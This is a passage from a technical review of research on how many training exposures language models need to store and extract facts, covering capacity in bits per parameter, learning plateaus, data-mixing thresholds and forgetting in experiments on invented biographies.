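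Mixed training therefore changes what the test measures. The 9.7% measures how well a model can extract facts after pretraining on biographies alone, whereas the 86.6% also reflects how many questions about other people have influenced the way it stores the biographies. A researcher estimating a threshold from mixed training should use only the held-out people, because each question-answer pair about a person adds to that person's exposure count.

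The questions can have some of this effect even when their answers are wrong. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, one model first trained on requests that paired each country with another country's capital. It later scored 68.1% on new capitals, averaged over two untrained prompts, compared with 1.2% for the model trained only on statements. Requests about currencies raised that accuracy to 94.4%. Requests also helped when they covered only 5% of the target facts, with accuracy on the others reaching 38% with the list-style prompt.

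Ordinary pretraining data lies between the two designs. The web contains questions and answers, but in a much smaller proportion than four to one. Allen-Zhu and Li note that about 2% of Llama's training tokens came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They found that a larger share of questions improved held-out accuracy, so we shouldn't expect a model trained on web text to reach 86.6%.

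### Generating an answer and recognising one

Asking the model to name Anya's employer tests recall, while asking whether she worked for Meta Platforms tests recognition. Davidson and colleagues compared the two in their study of the generation–verification gap, the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges proposed ones.

The training data consisted only of ten paraphrases of each of the 150 invented facts, such as the one about the cure Hoibalbali, and included none of the test questions. Each pass over the data therefore gave ten exposures per fact. After every pass, the researchers tested the eight models, which came from four families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers didn't need to fine-tune them on questions about half the facts.

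To test recall, the researchers asked what cures the disease. To test recognition, they proposed either the correct cure or a wrong one and averaged the accuracy on the two, so guessing would score 50%. They asked each recognition question in two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset any tendency to agree. They also asked control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check whether the model had started to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for every disease.

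Recognition came before recall in all eight models, and at some stages it was well above chance while recall was still near zero. The training loss fell steadily as the gap between the two opened and closed, so the loss curve did not show when either ability appeared.

Davidson and colleagues plot the results of these experiments as curves without giving exact percentages, but they do report percentages for larger models on real facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recalled 50% of basketball scores from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, which gives a recognition accuracy of 84%. Across share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, it averaged 45% on recall and 73% on recognition, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 65% and 83%.

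These gaps look larger than they are because recognition scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its expected accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 50%, the averaged recognition scores fall from 73% to 46% for GPT-5.4 and from 83% to 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each within a point of the model's recall score. For the basketball scores, corrected recognition is still higher than recall, at 68% against 50%. Guessing also can't explain the results with invented facts, where recognition was clearly above chance even when there was almost no recall. The finding that recognition comes before recall seems solid to me, but the averages for the larger models are weak evidence of the size of the gap.

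Recall is the right measure of whether a model can tell a user where Anya was born. Recognition is better for detecting early learning, but it is less specific. When Davidson and colleagues later trained the models on a different answer to the same question, the models gave the new answer when asked directly but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. In a recognition test, a model might also reject a wrong answer only because the name is unfamiliar, so a wrong cure should be one that the model has learned for another disease.

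### From scores to a threshold

The table below gives hypothetical results for one model. It assumes 400 people per exposure count and one question about each person, asked once with four answer options and once without options.

| Exposure count | Four options, raw | Four options, corrected for guessing | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 11% |
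| 16 | 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 64 | 92% | 89% | 67% |
| 256 | 98% | 97% | 89% |

The first step is to correct for guessing. At four exposures, the raw score of 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 33%, where 0.25 is the guessing rate. This rate should come from the group with zero exposures. The formula assumes that a model either knows a fact or guesses at random, which is only approximately true. It worked fairly well in a test by Allen-Zhu and Li, where a model wrote a person's birth month before saying whether it was even. The model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time, so the formula predicts 95.5% correct answers, and the model got 94.2% right.

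The second step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to accuracy against the logarithm of the exposure count *n*:

*k*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *n* − log₂ *n*₅₀)))

Here *n*₅₀ is the exposure count at which half the facts can be extracted from the model, and *b* describes how steeply the curve rises with each doubling. The fit finds the values that make the observed numbers of correct answers most probable. Fitting the raw scores, with the guessing rate built into the curve, is better than fitting corrected scores, which can be negative. The zero-exposure group provides the guessing rate but can't be placed on the curve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

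The threshold for free answers is 32 exposures, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 36. For the four-option test, it is 8 exposures, with an interval of about 7 to 9 if the guessing rate is exactly 25%. The first threshold is four times the second, even though the model and its training are the same. Setting the threshold at 90% instead of 50% would raise it to about 280 exposures for free answers, slightly beyond the largest group in the table.

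These intervals account only for the choice of people, not for variation between training runs. If there are several questions about each person, the researcher should calculate the intervals by resampling people rather than individual answers.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) provides some evidence for the S-shape. In that study, a curve of this kind, based on model size and how often a topic appears in the training data, explained about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models. That is a reasonable fit for observational data, but individual experiments may show a different shape. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance with repeated text improved up to about 20 exposures and then fell sharply as the model overfitted. A logistic curve cannot rise and then fall, so the researcher should plot the scores before fitting one. If accuracy levels off well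 below 100%, the curve also needs a lower ceiling, and the researcher has to say whether the threshold means half of all facts or half of the ceiling.

Gaber and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the raw exposure count, which suited their purpose of comparing the value of an exposure in one language with that of an exposure in another. A straight line would be a poor way to find a threshold when most of the improvement comes at low counts.

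Reporting only whether a group passes a fixed mark can make gradual learning look sudden. In the free-answer column, each doubling of the exposure count roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, with no sudden jump. But if the pass mark is 80%, the model fails at 64 exposures and passes at 256, so it appears to learn the facts between those counts. With a pass mark of 60%, the apparent jump comes between 16 and 64, and with 30% it comes between 4 and 16.

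All-or-nothing scoring has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher counts a person as learned only if the model answers all six questions about them correctly. If the answers were independent and each had the accuracy shown in the free-answer column, the share of people learned would be close to zero at 16 exposures, 9% at 64 and 50% at 256. The same happens with a single answer of several tokens, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. To find out whether a jump is real, the researcher can add groups with intermediate exposure counts and measure the probability of the correct answer after the question. If that probability rises smoothly through the jump, the scoring rule is the likely cause.

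## Exposure counts in models trained only on invented biographies

The number of exposures a fact needs depends partly on how much else the model has to store. In a 2024 study of knowledge capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on populations of 10,000 to 20 million invented people, with no other text. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per person, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100.

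### How loss becomes a number of bits

A model that has learned the 200 possible birth cities but nothing about Anya gives each city equal probability. Its loss on Princeton, her birthplace, is ln 200, or 7.6 bits after dividing by ln 2. If training raises the probability of Princeton to one half, the loss falls to 1 bit, so the model has stored 6.6 bits about her birthplace. At a probability of 1, it has stored all 7.6 bits. A model that confidently predicts the wrong city has a loss above 7.6 bits, so its score is negative.

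Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on the tokens that state a person's attributes and ignore stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance". They count 47.6 bits of attributes per person, the 46.6 bits in bioS plus one for a randomly chosen pronoun.

Names add more bits. A model can't predict whose biography comes next, so even a perfect model of 100,000 people gives each name a probability of only 1 in 100,000. That is 1,600 times the probability of guessing a name at random from all 160 million possible names. The difference is worth log₂ 1,600, or 10.6 bits per name, which brings the total to 58.2 bits per person. In a larger population, each name carries fewer bits because the people make up a larger share of the possible names.

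The capacity ratio *R* is the number of stored bits divided by the number of parameters:

*R* = *N* × [log₂(*N*₀ / e^(*p*₁)) + log₂(*S*₀ / e^(*p*₂))] / *P*

Here *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names, and *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. *p*₁ is the average loss on a name, *p*₂ is the average loss on all of a person's attributes together, and *P* is the number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the parameters for tokens that never occur in the biographies, so they count 88 million parameters in the smallest standard GPT-2 model, which is usually listed at 124 million.

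### 1,000 exposures and 100 exposures

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. With 1,000 exposures per person, the highest capacity ratio was at least 2 for each population size, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models learned the attributes almost perfectly when the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The highest ratio also stayed at 2 or above when the researchers used an artificial dataset and varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000. The evidence is weaker for populations of 2 million people or more, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model size for each.

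With 100 exposures, the highest ratio was at least 1. The table below applies both ratios to a model with 1 million parameters.

| Exposures per person | Bits stored | People at 46.6 bits each | People if names and pronouns count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 million | 42,900 | 33,400 |
| 100 | 1 million | 21,500 | 16,400 |

The last column uses the paper's own counting method, which gives about 60 bits per person at these population sizes. For near-perfect accuracy at 1,000 exposures, 30,000 people would be a safer number, based on the ratio of 1.8. The lower row is an extrapolation, since the smallest population Allen-Zhu and Li used with 100 exposures was 50,000 people.

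A model needs 1,000 exposures to each person only when it is being filled to its limit. A model with 10 million parameters would need to store only 0.2 bits per parameter to hold the same 33,400 people, so 100 exposures should be plenty. In the bioS experiments described earlier, the smallest model had about 15 times as many parameters as it needed to store 100,000 people at 1 bit per parameter, so a lack of space doesn't explain why it failed to answer questions after hundreds of exposures to one fixed text.

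At 100 exposures, the limit on how much a model stores must be how quickly it learns rather than its size, because a model of the same size stores twice as much after 1,000. Comparisons between model designs support this. With 100 exposures, the Llama and Mistral designs stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and GPT-2 stored more than 1.5 times less without its feed-forward layers, which process each token's hidden state separately. With 1,000 exposures, these differences almost disappeared. Learning is probably slow because facts about many people are stored in the same parameters. An update that helps with one person can disturb what the model has stored about others, and the fuller the model is, the more exposures it takes to correct this.

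The number of passes needed to reach 1,000 exposures depended on the data. In the main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li generated a new biography for each exposure, with random templates in random order, so 1,000 exposures took less than one pass over the possible texts. Individual sentences still recurred, since each attribute had about 50 templates and each wording of Anya's birthplace would therefore appear about 20 times. In another version, each person had one fixed biography, so 1,000 exposures took 1,000 passes. In a third, Llama 2 wrote 40 biographies per person, so 1,000 exposures took 25 passes.

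Models trained on each of the three versions stored about 2 bits per parameter, with slightly lower values for the fixed biographies and those by Llama 2. This calculation includes every memorised fact, even those from the fixed biographies, which can rarely be extracted. Allen-Zhu and Li used the held-out-people test to check extraction for the varied biographies. Most of the memorised facts were extractable, although models right at their capacity limit gave about 1.2 times fewer correct answers on this test than when continuing biographies.

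### Other measurements of bits per parameter

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) partly reproduced the result in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions and answers covering up to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, such as a boss or best friend, and four other attributes. The models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter. Earlier runs with four relations and a different way of scaling the training settings had reached 2 bits per parameter, so the exact value seems to depend on details of the set-up.

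*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-2-style models trained on sequences of 64 random tokens. Random sequences have no names to link to facts and no grammar to learn, so this figure measures pure memorisation and doesn't show that 2 bits per parameter is too low for biographies. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that rounding trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, although rounding to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

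Experiments by Morris and colleagues provide separate evidence that the exposure count matters. They trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so each sequence in their largest dataset of 8 million appeared about 256 times. Their most closely examined model memorised only about 55% as many bits from this dataset as from smaller ones. They expected the total to keep rising with longer training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which several models had zero measured memorisation on the largest datasets after 16,000 steps. The adapters had learned the statistics of random tokens, but had not yet stored any single sequence well enough to register on the measure.

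*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the figures for biographies and random tokens into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Some results fall outside this range. For example, small models trained on random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. Their capacity still grew roughly in proportion to their size, so the linear relationship seems to hold more generally than any particular number of bits per parameter.

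Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the linear relationship. They trained one-layer models on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest model that could memorise every fact in a set. A model's width is the number of values in each hidden state. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of attention and feed-forward parameters grew far more slowly than the number of facts.

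But this count leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the table grew with the number of entities, and in the largest experiment it held 99% of all parameters. Counting every parameter, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more. I read the study as support for a limit of about 2 bits per parameter when the embedding table is included. It doesn't show how the other layers would scale with a fixed vocabulary, as in bioS, where new people reuse existing tokens.

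Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li, but reached about the same number of bits. They found that training slowed dramatically as the model approached the smallest possible width, which fits the explanation that a nearly full model needs many more exposures.

### A plateau before the model learns anyone

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines how models learn such facts during training. The standard model has eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. It trains on 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, so each person gets 32 exposures. The names and attributes come to only about 0.1 bits per parameter, so the model has plenty of space to store them.

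Each biography is new, with six sentences in random order and the full name in every sentence. Of the 25 templates for each attribute, the researchers use 20 to train on a given person and keep five for testing, so the model never trains on the test sentences about that person. The same five templates can still appear in other people's training biographies, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar questions. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

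The name and the type of attribute always come before the answer, so the loss is predictable for a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about individual people. Zucchet and colleagues call this loss the no-knowledge baseline. With their lists of cities, universities and other values, it is about 6.8 per attribute.

Learning went through three stages. The model first learned which values each attribute can take, and its loss quickly fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time, with accuracy near zero. The model began to link attributes to people only after this plateau. The same stages appeared with different learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a network that uses recurrence instead of attention.

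The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so each person must have had about the same number of exposures by the end of the plateau, whatever the population size. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which a model has to be trained on several biographies of the same person before it can distinguish that person's attributes from values that are just common. They also consider that training might get stuck where small changes to the parameters hardly reduce the loss.

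### What changes inside the model during the plateau

An attention layer lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. It gives each earlier token a weight, and these weights form the attention pattern. Earlier research suggests that a model recalls a fact in three steps. Attention in the first layer combines the parts of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers then retrieve information about the person, and attention in a late layer passes on the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

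Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau lasts until the late attention step works. Suppose the model predicts the wrong birthplace for Anya. Training can correct what the model stores at her name only if the prediction uses information from her name. As long as attention goes mainly to other words, most of the correction goes to those words too.

They tested this by training a reference model and saving copies of it at different times. They then trained a second model from the same starting parameters, but replaced its attention patterns throughout training with those of a saved copy. Patterns from later copies helped the second model learn faster, and most of this improvement came from copies saved during the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau.

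Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model was attending to the words that show which attribute comes next, such as "was born in", and less to the name. This helps it learn which answers are common but not which person each one belongs to. Attention to the name increased during the plateau, whereas the model learned to combine the parts of a name within the first few hundred steps.

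The replacement experiment is strong evidence that attention patterns cause much of the delay, because the researchers changed the patterns and the plateau disappeared. It is weaker evidence for the three-step account, since they replaced all the patterns at once. The measurements of attention to names are correlational, as Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge, and don't capture what the attention layers pass on. The reference model had also trained on the same people, so its patterns might have contained some information about individuals. Other experiments are needed to show whether what the model learns during the plateau also helps with new people.

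### Uneven exposure

In one such experiment, Zucchet and colleagues varied how often different people appear by ranking them and making the probability of choosing person *i* proportional to *i*^(−α). At α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and a higher α favours the people at the top of the ranking. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. In the standard run with α at 0.6, the most frequent person would have about 9,900 exposures and the least frequent about 13, instead of 32 each.

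The model soon sees enough biographies of the frequent people to learn how to recall facts, which shortens the plateau. After that, uneven exposure is a disadvantage, because most of what remains to be learned concerns people who rarely appear. Uneven exposure therefore helps most when the population is large or training is short, because the plateau would otherwise take up much of the run.

A warm-up avoids this trade-off by training the model on a small group first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, a model trained this way reached 94.92% accuracy. To check whether it had only benefited from a smaller population, Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on just 83,000 people throughout. That model got 97.72% of those people's attributes right, which would be only 63.26% of the attributes of all 128,000.

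The warm-up result also shows that the model can learn about a person from few exposures. In every warm-up tested with this population, at least three-quarters of the people were outside the first group, and they averaged 15 exposures or fewer. Even if the model got every attribute right for the first group, it must have got at least about 93% right for the others. In another run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned those 8,000 well and reached about 50% accuracy on the others, who had about 11 exposures each.

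### Unseen people and new people

As soon as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it began to make confident mistakes about people it had never seen. Zucchet and colleagues found that its loss on 16,000 unseen people rose above the no-knowledge baseline shortly after the plateau. An ideal model would stay at that baseline by spreading its probability over all possible answers. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about people it had trained on, so its confidence contains some information about whether it has seen a person before.

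Next, the researchers fine-tuned the trained model on new people only. It lost much of its accuracy on the original 64,000 people within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Accuracy fell further with more new people. Including biographies of the original people in the fine-tuning data helped the model recover later, but didn't prevent the initial drop. The model retained some facts even when its average loss on the original people returned to about the baseline.

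The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model had probably kept its general ability to recall facts and lost some of the facts themselves. Zucchet and colleagues found similar forgetting in a network without attention, which had one layer of 256 hidden units and had learned 8,192 random associations. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly damages the feed-forward layers, though they did not locate the lost facts in the language model. Fine-tuning on people whose facts the model had already partly learned did not cause the same sudden loss. When they continued training on the 120,000 people who had appeared infrequently in the earlier run, accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

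### A shared cost and a cost per person

These results suggest that the model learns in two stages. It first learns how to recall any person's attributes, and exposures to different people all contribute to this. It then learns each person's own attributes, which takes exposures to that person. If Anya is in a population where everyone has 15 exposures, the model may use up many of hers during the plateau. If it has already learned how to recall attributes from exposures to other people, the same 15 exposures may be enough for it to learn most of hers.

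The warm-up is the best evidence for this reading, because training on a small group helped the model learn everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues also trained models on several groups of people in turn, and later groups became easier to learn until the learning rate had fallen too far. They did not estimate the two parts separately, so the division is an inference from their experiments.

The plateau lasted for more training steps when there were more people, and its length seems to depend on how soon the model sees enough biographies of the same people. The number of exposures needed per person depends on how full the model is. A model with plenty of space learned half of a person's attributes in about 11 exposures, while Allen-Zhu and Li needed hundreds more to fill a model to 2 bits per parameter. If the plateau ended as early in their models as in the standard run of Zucchet and colleagues,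 where it took fewer than 32 exposures, it can explain only a small part of the difference Allen-Zhu and Li found between 100 and 1,000 exposures.

A more direct test would train a model on one population until it recalls facts well, then add a second population with assigned exposure counts while continuing to train on the first to limit forgetting. Comparing the second population's thresholds with those of a model trained from scratch would give an estimate of how many exposures go toward learning the general ability to recall, which all facts share. Both models would have to end with the same fraction of their capacity in use, since a difference in remaining capacity could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in the ability to recall.

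## Exposure counts when the entities are mixed into ordinary text

A model trained only on biographies has little to learn apart from the people in them. When the biographies are mixed into ordinary text, the same parameters also have to store grammar, common phrases and facts about the real world. An exposure count that is enough when training on biographies alone can be useless in this mixture.

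In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on biographies of 320,000 invented people mixed with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In one comparison, they varied the mixing ratio and adjusted the training length so that each person had about 400 exposures at every ratio.

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per person | Accuracy |
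|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | 400 | 87.1% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 400 | 39.7% |
| 20% | 64 billion | 400 | 0.5% |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so at a mixing ratio of 20% the model learned almost nothing from 400 exposures.

The biographies follow the bioS recipe but omit the work city. Each exposure puts the five sentences in a new order and picks one of five templates for each. The test gives the model the start of one sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and requires every token of the answer to be right. The model has to link the fact to the name, but the test is easier than a question with unfamiliar wording because the model saw the same wording in training.

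### Sudden changes with model size and mixing ratio

Gu and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, at mixing ratios from 10% to 40%. At each ratio, accuracy stayed near zero until model size passed a critical value, then rose quickly to above 60%. The critical size was larger at lower ratios.

Results were similar when the model size was fixed and the ratio varied. The model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing at ratios up to 25% and improved steadily above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million people, still had near-zero accuracy at a ratio of 30% but reached 80% accuracy at a ratio of 40%. Accuracy also jumped in shorter runs with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and far fewer people.

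To test whether longer training would help with rare biographies, the researchers kept the ratio at 20% and trained the smaller model 16 times as long and the larger one 4 times as long. Going by the dataset sizes, each person then had about 3,200 exposures in the smaller model's training and 200 in the larger one's (the paper seems to swap the two figures). Accuracy stayed near zero in both models.

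The model clearly needs more exposures to each person as the biographies become rarer in the training mix. At mixing ratios above 40%, the required training grew roughly in inverse proportion to the ratio, as it would if the number of exposures needed were fixed. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as a power law fitted to higher ratios predicted, and more than twice as many as an exponential curve predicted. The fits use only a few ratios, so the exact form of the growth is uncertain.

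The sharpest change came when Gu and colleagues left some of the 1.28 million people out of training. The mixing ratio stayed at 20%, so each remaining person appeared more often. The paper's percentages appear to include the omitted people, and the last column below corrects for this.

| People in training | Exposures per person | Accuracy on these people |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 200 | 94% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 75% |
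| 720,000 | 89 | 71% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 2% |
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 0.4% |

Leaving out 44% of the people thus let the model learn the equivalent of about 510,000 people, up from practically none. Limited capacity can't explain why the model failed with the full population, because the attributes of 1.28 million people come to about 60 million bits, and a model of this size could hold around 800 million at 2 bits per parameter.

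### Why a model with room for the facts may store none of them

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps with an argument about how a model of limited size can reach the lowest total loss. Suppose that it can store *M* bits about its training data, and that *m* of them are about the biographies. With a mixing ratio of *r*, its total loss is

*L* = *r* × *L*₁(*m*) + (1 − *r*) × *L*₂(*M* − *m*)

where *L*₁ is the loss on the biographies and *L*₂ the loss on web text.

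Assume that every fact in the biographies is equally frequent. Let *p* be the probability that a prediction in the biographies concerns one particular fact, and *H* the number of bits in all the facts together. Then, for *m* up to *H*,

*L*₁(*m*) = *C*₁ + *p*(*H* − *m*)

so each stored bit lowers the loss by *p*, whichever fact it belongs to. A birthday takes about twice as many bits as a birth city, but storing it also removes about twice as much loss, so neither is a better use of the space.

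Web text is different because some of its patterns are much more common than others. The first bits can cover the most common patterns, and later bits cover rarer ones. Experiments on model size suggest a power law, which for *k* stored bits is

*L*₂(*k*) = *C*₂ + *A* / *k*^α

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the losses that remain no matter how much the model stores, *A* is a constant, and α is between 0 and 1. Storing one more bit about web text lowers this loss by about α*A* / *k*^(α+1), which shrinks as *k* grows.

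Now suppose all *M* bits are about web text. Replacing one of them with a bit about the biographies lowers the total loss only if

*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × α*A* / *M*^(α+1)

If the first replacement doesn't help, later ones won't either, because each removes more useful bits about web text than the last. Total loss is then lowest when the model stores nothing about the invented people.

For example, suppose a fact comes up once in every 100 million predictions. Storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by one hundred-millionth of a bit. If storing a bit about web text instead lowers the loss by twice as much, the space is better used for web text. The same is true of every fact with this frequency, so a model at the lowest possible loss stores none of them.

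In a larger model, an extra bit about web text is worth less. Once it is worth only as much as a bit about the biographies, all additional space goes to the biographies until they are complete. For 320,000 people, *H* is about 15 million bits, which takes about 7.5 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The theory therefore predicts a steep rise over a narrow range of model sizes, which looks like a jump when the tested models differ by tens of millions of parameters.

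### Threshold frequency and model size

The frequency of a fact in the whole corpus is *f* = *r* × *p*. When *r* is small, the condition above gives a threshold frequency of

*f*₀ ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues tested this relation with biographies of 10,000 people in 100 groups, where the most frequent group appeared 1,000 times as often as the least frequent. The biographies made up 1% of the training text. For each model size, they went through the groups from most to least frequent and took the frequency of the first group with accuracy below 80% as the threshold. The threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. The loss on web text gave a value of 0.283 for α, which predicts a power of 1.283, reasonably close to the measured value for such a simple theory.

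Suppose a model with 100 million parameters needs 1,000 exposures to learn a fact in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. A model ten times as large could learn facts that are 10^1.152, or about 14, times rarer, so it would need about 70 exposures (about 52 with the predicted power of 1.283). If the corpus also grew tenfold, the same frequency would correspond to about 700 exposures, only about 30% fewer than the smaller model needed.

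The 1% experiment also shows that there is no general critical mixing ratio. Even at 1%, some people appeared often enough for the model to learn them, while in other experiments a model learned nobody at 20% because the biography text was divided among over a million people.

The law fits less well in the experiments where every person appeared equally often. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn when each biography appeared about once per 110 million tokens, and the 410-million-parameter model began when each appeared about once per 380 million. The threshold frequency therefore fell by a factor of 3 to 4, whereas a power of 1.152 predicts a factor of nearly 8. One possible reason is that the larger model had fewer than 90 exposures per person at its threshold, while the theory assumes that the model has trained long enough to reach the lowest loss its size allows.

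The theory also assumes that the web text contains nothing useful for predicting the biographies, and it describes loss rather than accuracy. It predicts the same threshold for all five attributes, but with 720,000 people the larger model got about 78% of majors right and only 50% of birth dates. Exact-match scoring probably explains part of that gap, because a model that has learned only the month and year of a birth date gets no credit.

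Shorter texts can help because more of them fit into the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues tested this in continued pretraining on about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies at a mixing ratio of 10%. They added short entries with just a name, birth date and occupation. When the entries came to 30% of the original biography tokens, the model learned about 20 times as many birth dates.

### Biographies as a tiny share of the corpus

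No one would train a practical model on text that was 20% about invented people. Wei and colleagues inserted texts that made up only 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of a 500-billion-token corpus. They repeated these texts according to the randomly assigned duplicate counts described earlier, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each corpus.

The larger corpus weakened memorisation at a given count on nearly every test, and the larger models memorised more than the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. By that rule, 16 duplicates in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 80 in 500 billion. The experiment supports the direction of this effect better than it supports exact proportionality, because no text appeared 80 times and the models trained on the larger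 corpus also received about five times as many updates.

Each invented biography gives a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random identifier. The researchers tested the model on these details with different amounts of context. For example, when asking where Dora Sloan studied, they could give the model the rest of her biography, only the part before the university, only her name and nationality, or only her name. The model either chose from 10 candidates (15 for email addresses) or wrote the answer itself.

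The nearly perfect accuracy after 16 duplicates, mentioned earlier, came from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, when the prompt included most of the biography. The model did worse when it had to write the answer instead of choosing from options. When the prompt gave only the name and nationality, it also did worse on details from later in the biography, probably because the prompt left out more of the text that preceded them in training.

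Some details did not follow this pattern. The models could write email addresses with every type of prompt, although the addresses come near the end. They could write the random identifier after the full preceding text, but after the name alone they wrote a generic statement instead. When the models saw only the name and nationality and had to choose from candidates, accuracy stayed below 50% for occupations even at high counts but was nearly perfect for the other details. All the facts in a biography have the same exposure count, so these differences must come from the facts themselves, their position or the test.

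Wei and colleagues also checked whether the inserted texts affected one another. They trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one of the three kinds of inserted text: passages and paraphrases, personal information, or test questions. The results closely matched those of the model trained on all three. At this small share of the corpus, the kinds of inserted text seem to have a negligible effect on one another.

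### Too many repetitions

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, report that accuracy can fall again if a fact appears too often. They trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens of web text, and later on 75 and 100 billion. They inserted 28,108 statements into this text, each between 10 and 10,000 times. They then gave each model questions with four possible answers and counted the answer with the lowest perplexity (the most probable wording) as its choice.

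The statements are real facts from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers removed passages that contained all the parts of a fact, but a model could still guess, for example, that a bottle is made of glass. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the first few exposures than results with randomly assigned facts.

Accuracy rose with the number of insertions, reached a peak and then declined, eventually below that of a model with no insertions. Larger models peaked at fewer insertions, while larger corpora raised accuracy and moved the peak to higher counts. Lv and colleagues describe accuracy after *F* insertions with the curve

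*P*(*F*) = *a* × *F*^*b* × e^(−*cF*)

which has its maximum at *F* = *b*/*c*. The curve gives zero accuracy for a fact that never appeared, although guessing among four options would score 25%, so it can't describe raw accuracy at very low counts. A second formula predicts the peak from the total computation used in training. With fixed constants, that formula lowers the peak whenever computation increases, which contradicts the finding that a larger corpus raises it. It would have to be fitted separately for each corpus size.

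All the facts in a run had the same count, so inserting each one more often also made the inserted text a larger share of training. If a statement takes about 10 tokens, 10,000 insertions of every fact come to 2.8 billion tokens, or about 5% of the smallest corpus. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models can become significantly worse when more than 3% of the corpus is repeated data. The decline may therefore come from the total amount of repetition, and might not occur if only one fact were inserted 10,000 times into otherwise ordinary text.

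### A gradual curve

Gaber and colleagues found a much smoother, roughly logarithmic curve in models they trained on one language at a time, before their bilingual experiments. They used the curve's shape to choose the exposure counts for the bilingual runs, so its horizontal axis is the number of exposures per fact, not the mixing ratio.

Each fact had only 200 to 300 different texts per language, so many exposures on the steep part of the curve add a new wording, while most on the flat part repeat an old one. The curve can't show whether accuracy levels off because the model has had enough exposures or because the new wordings have run out.

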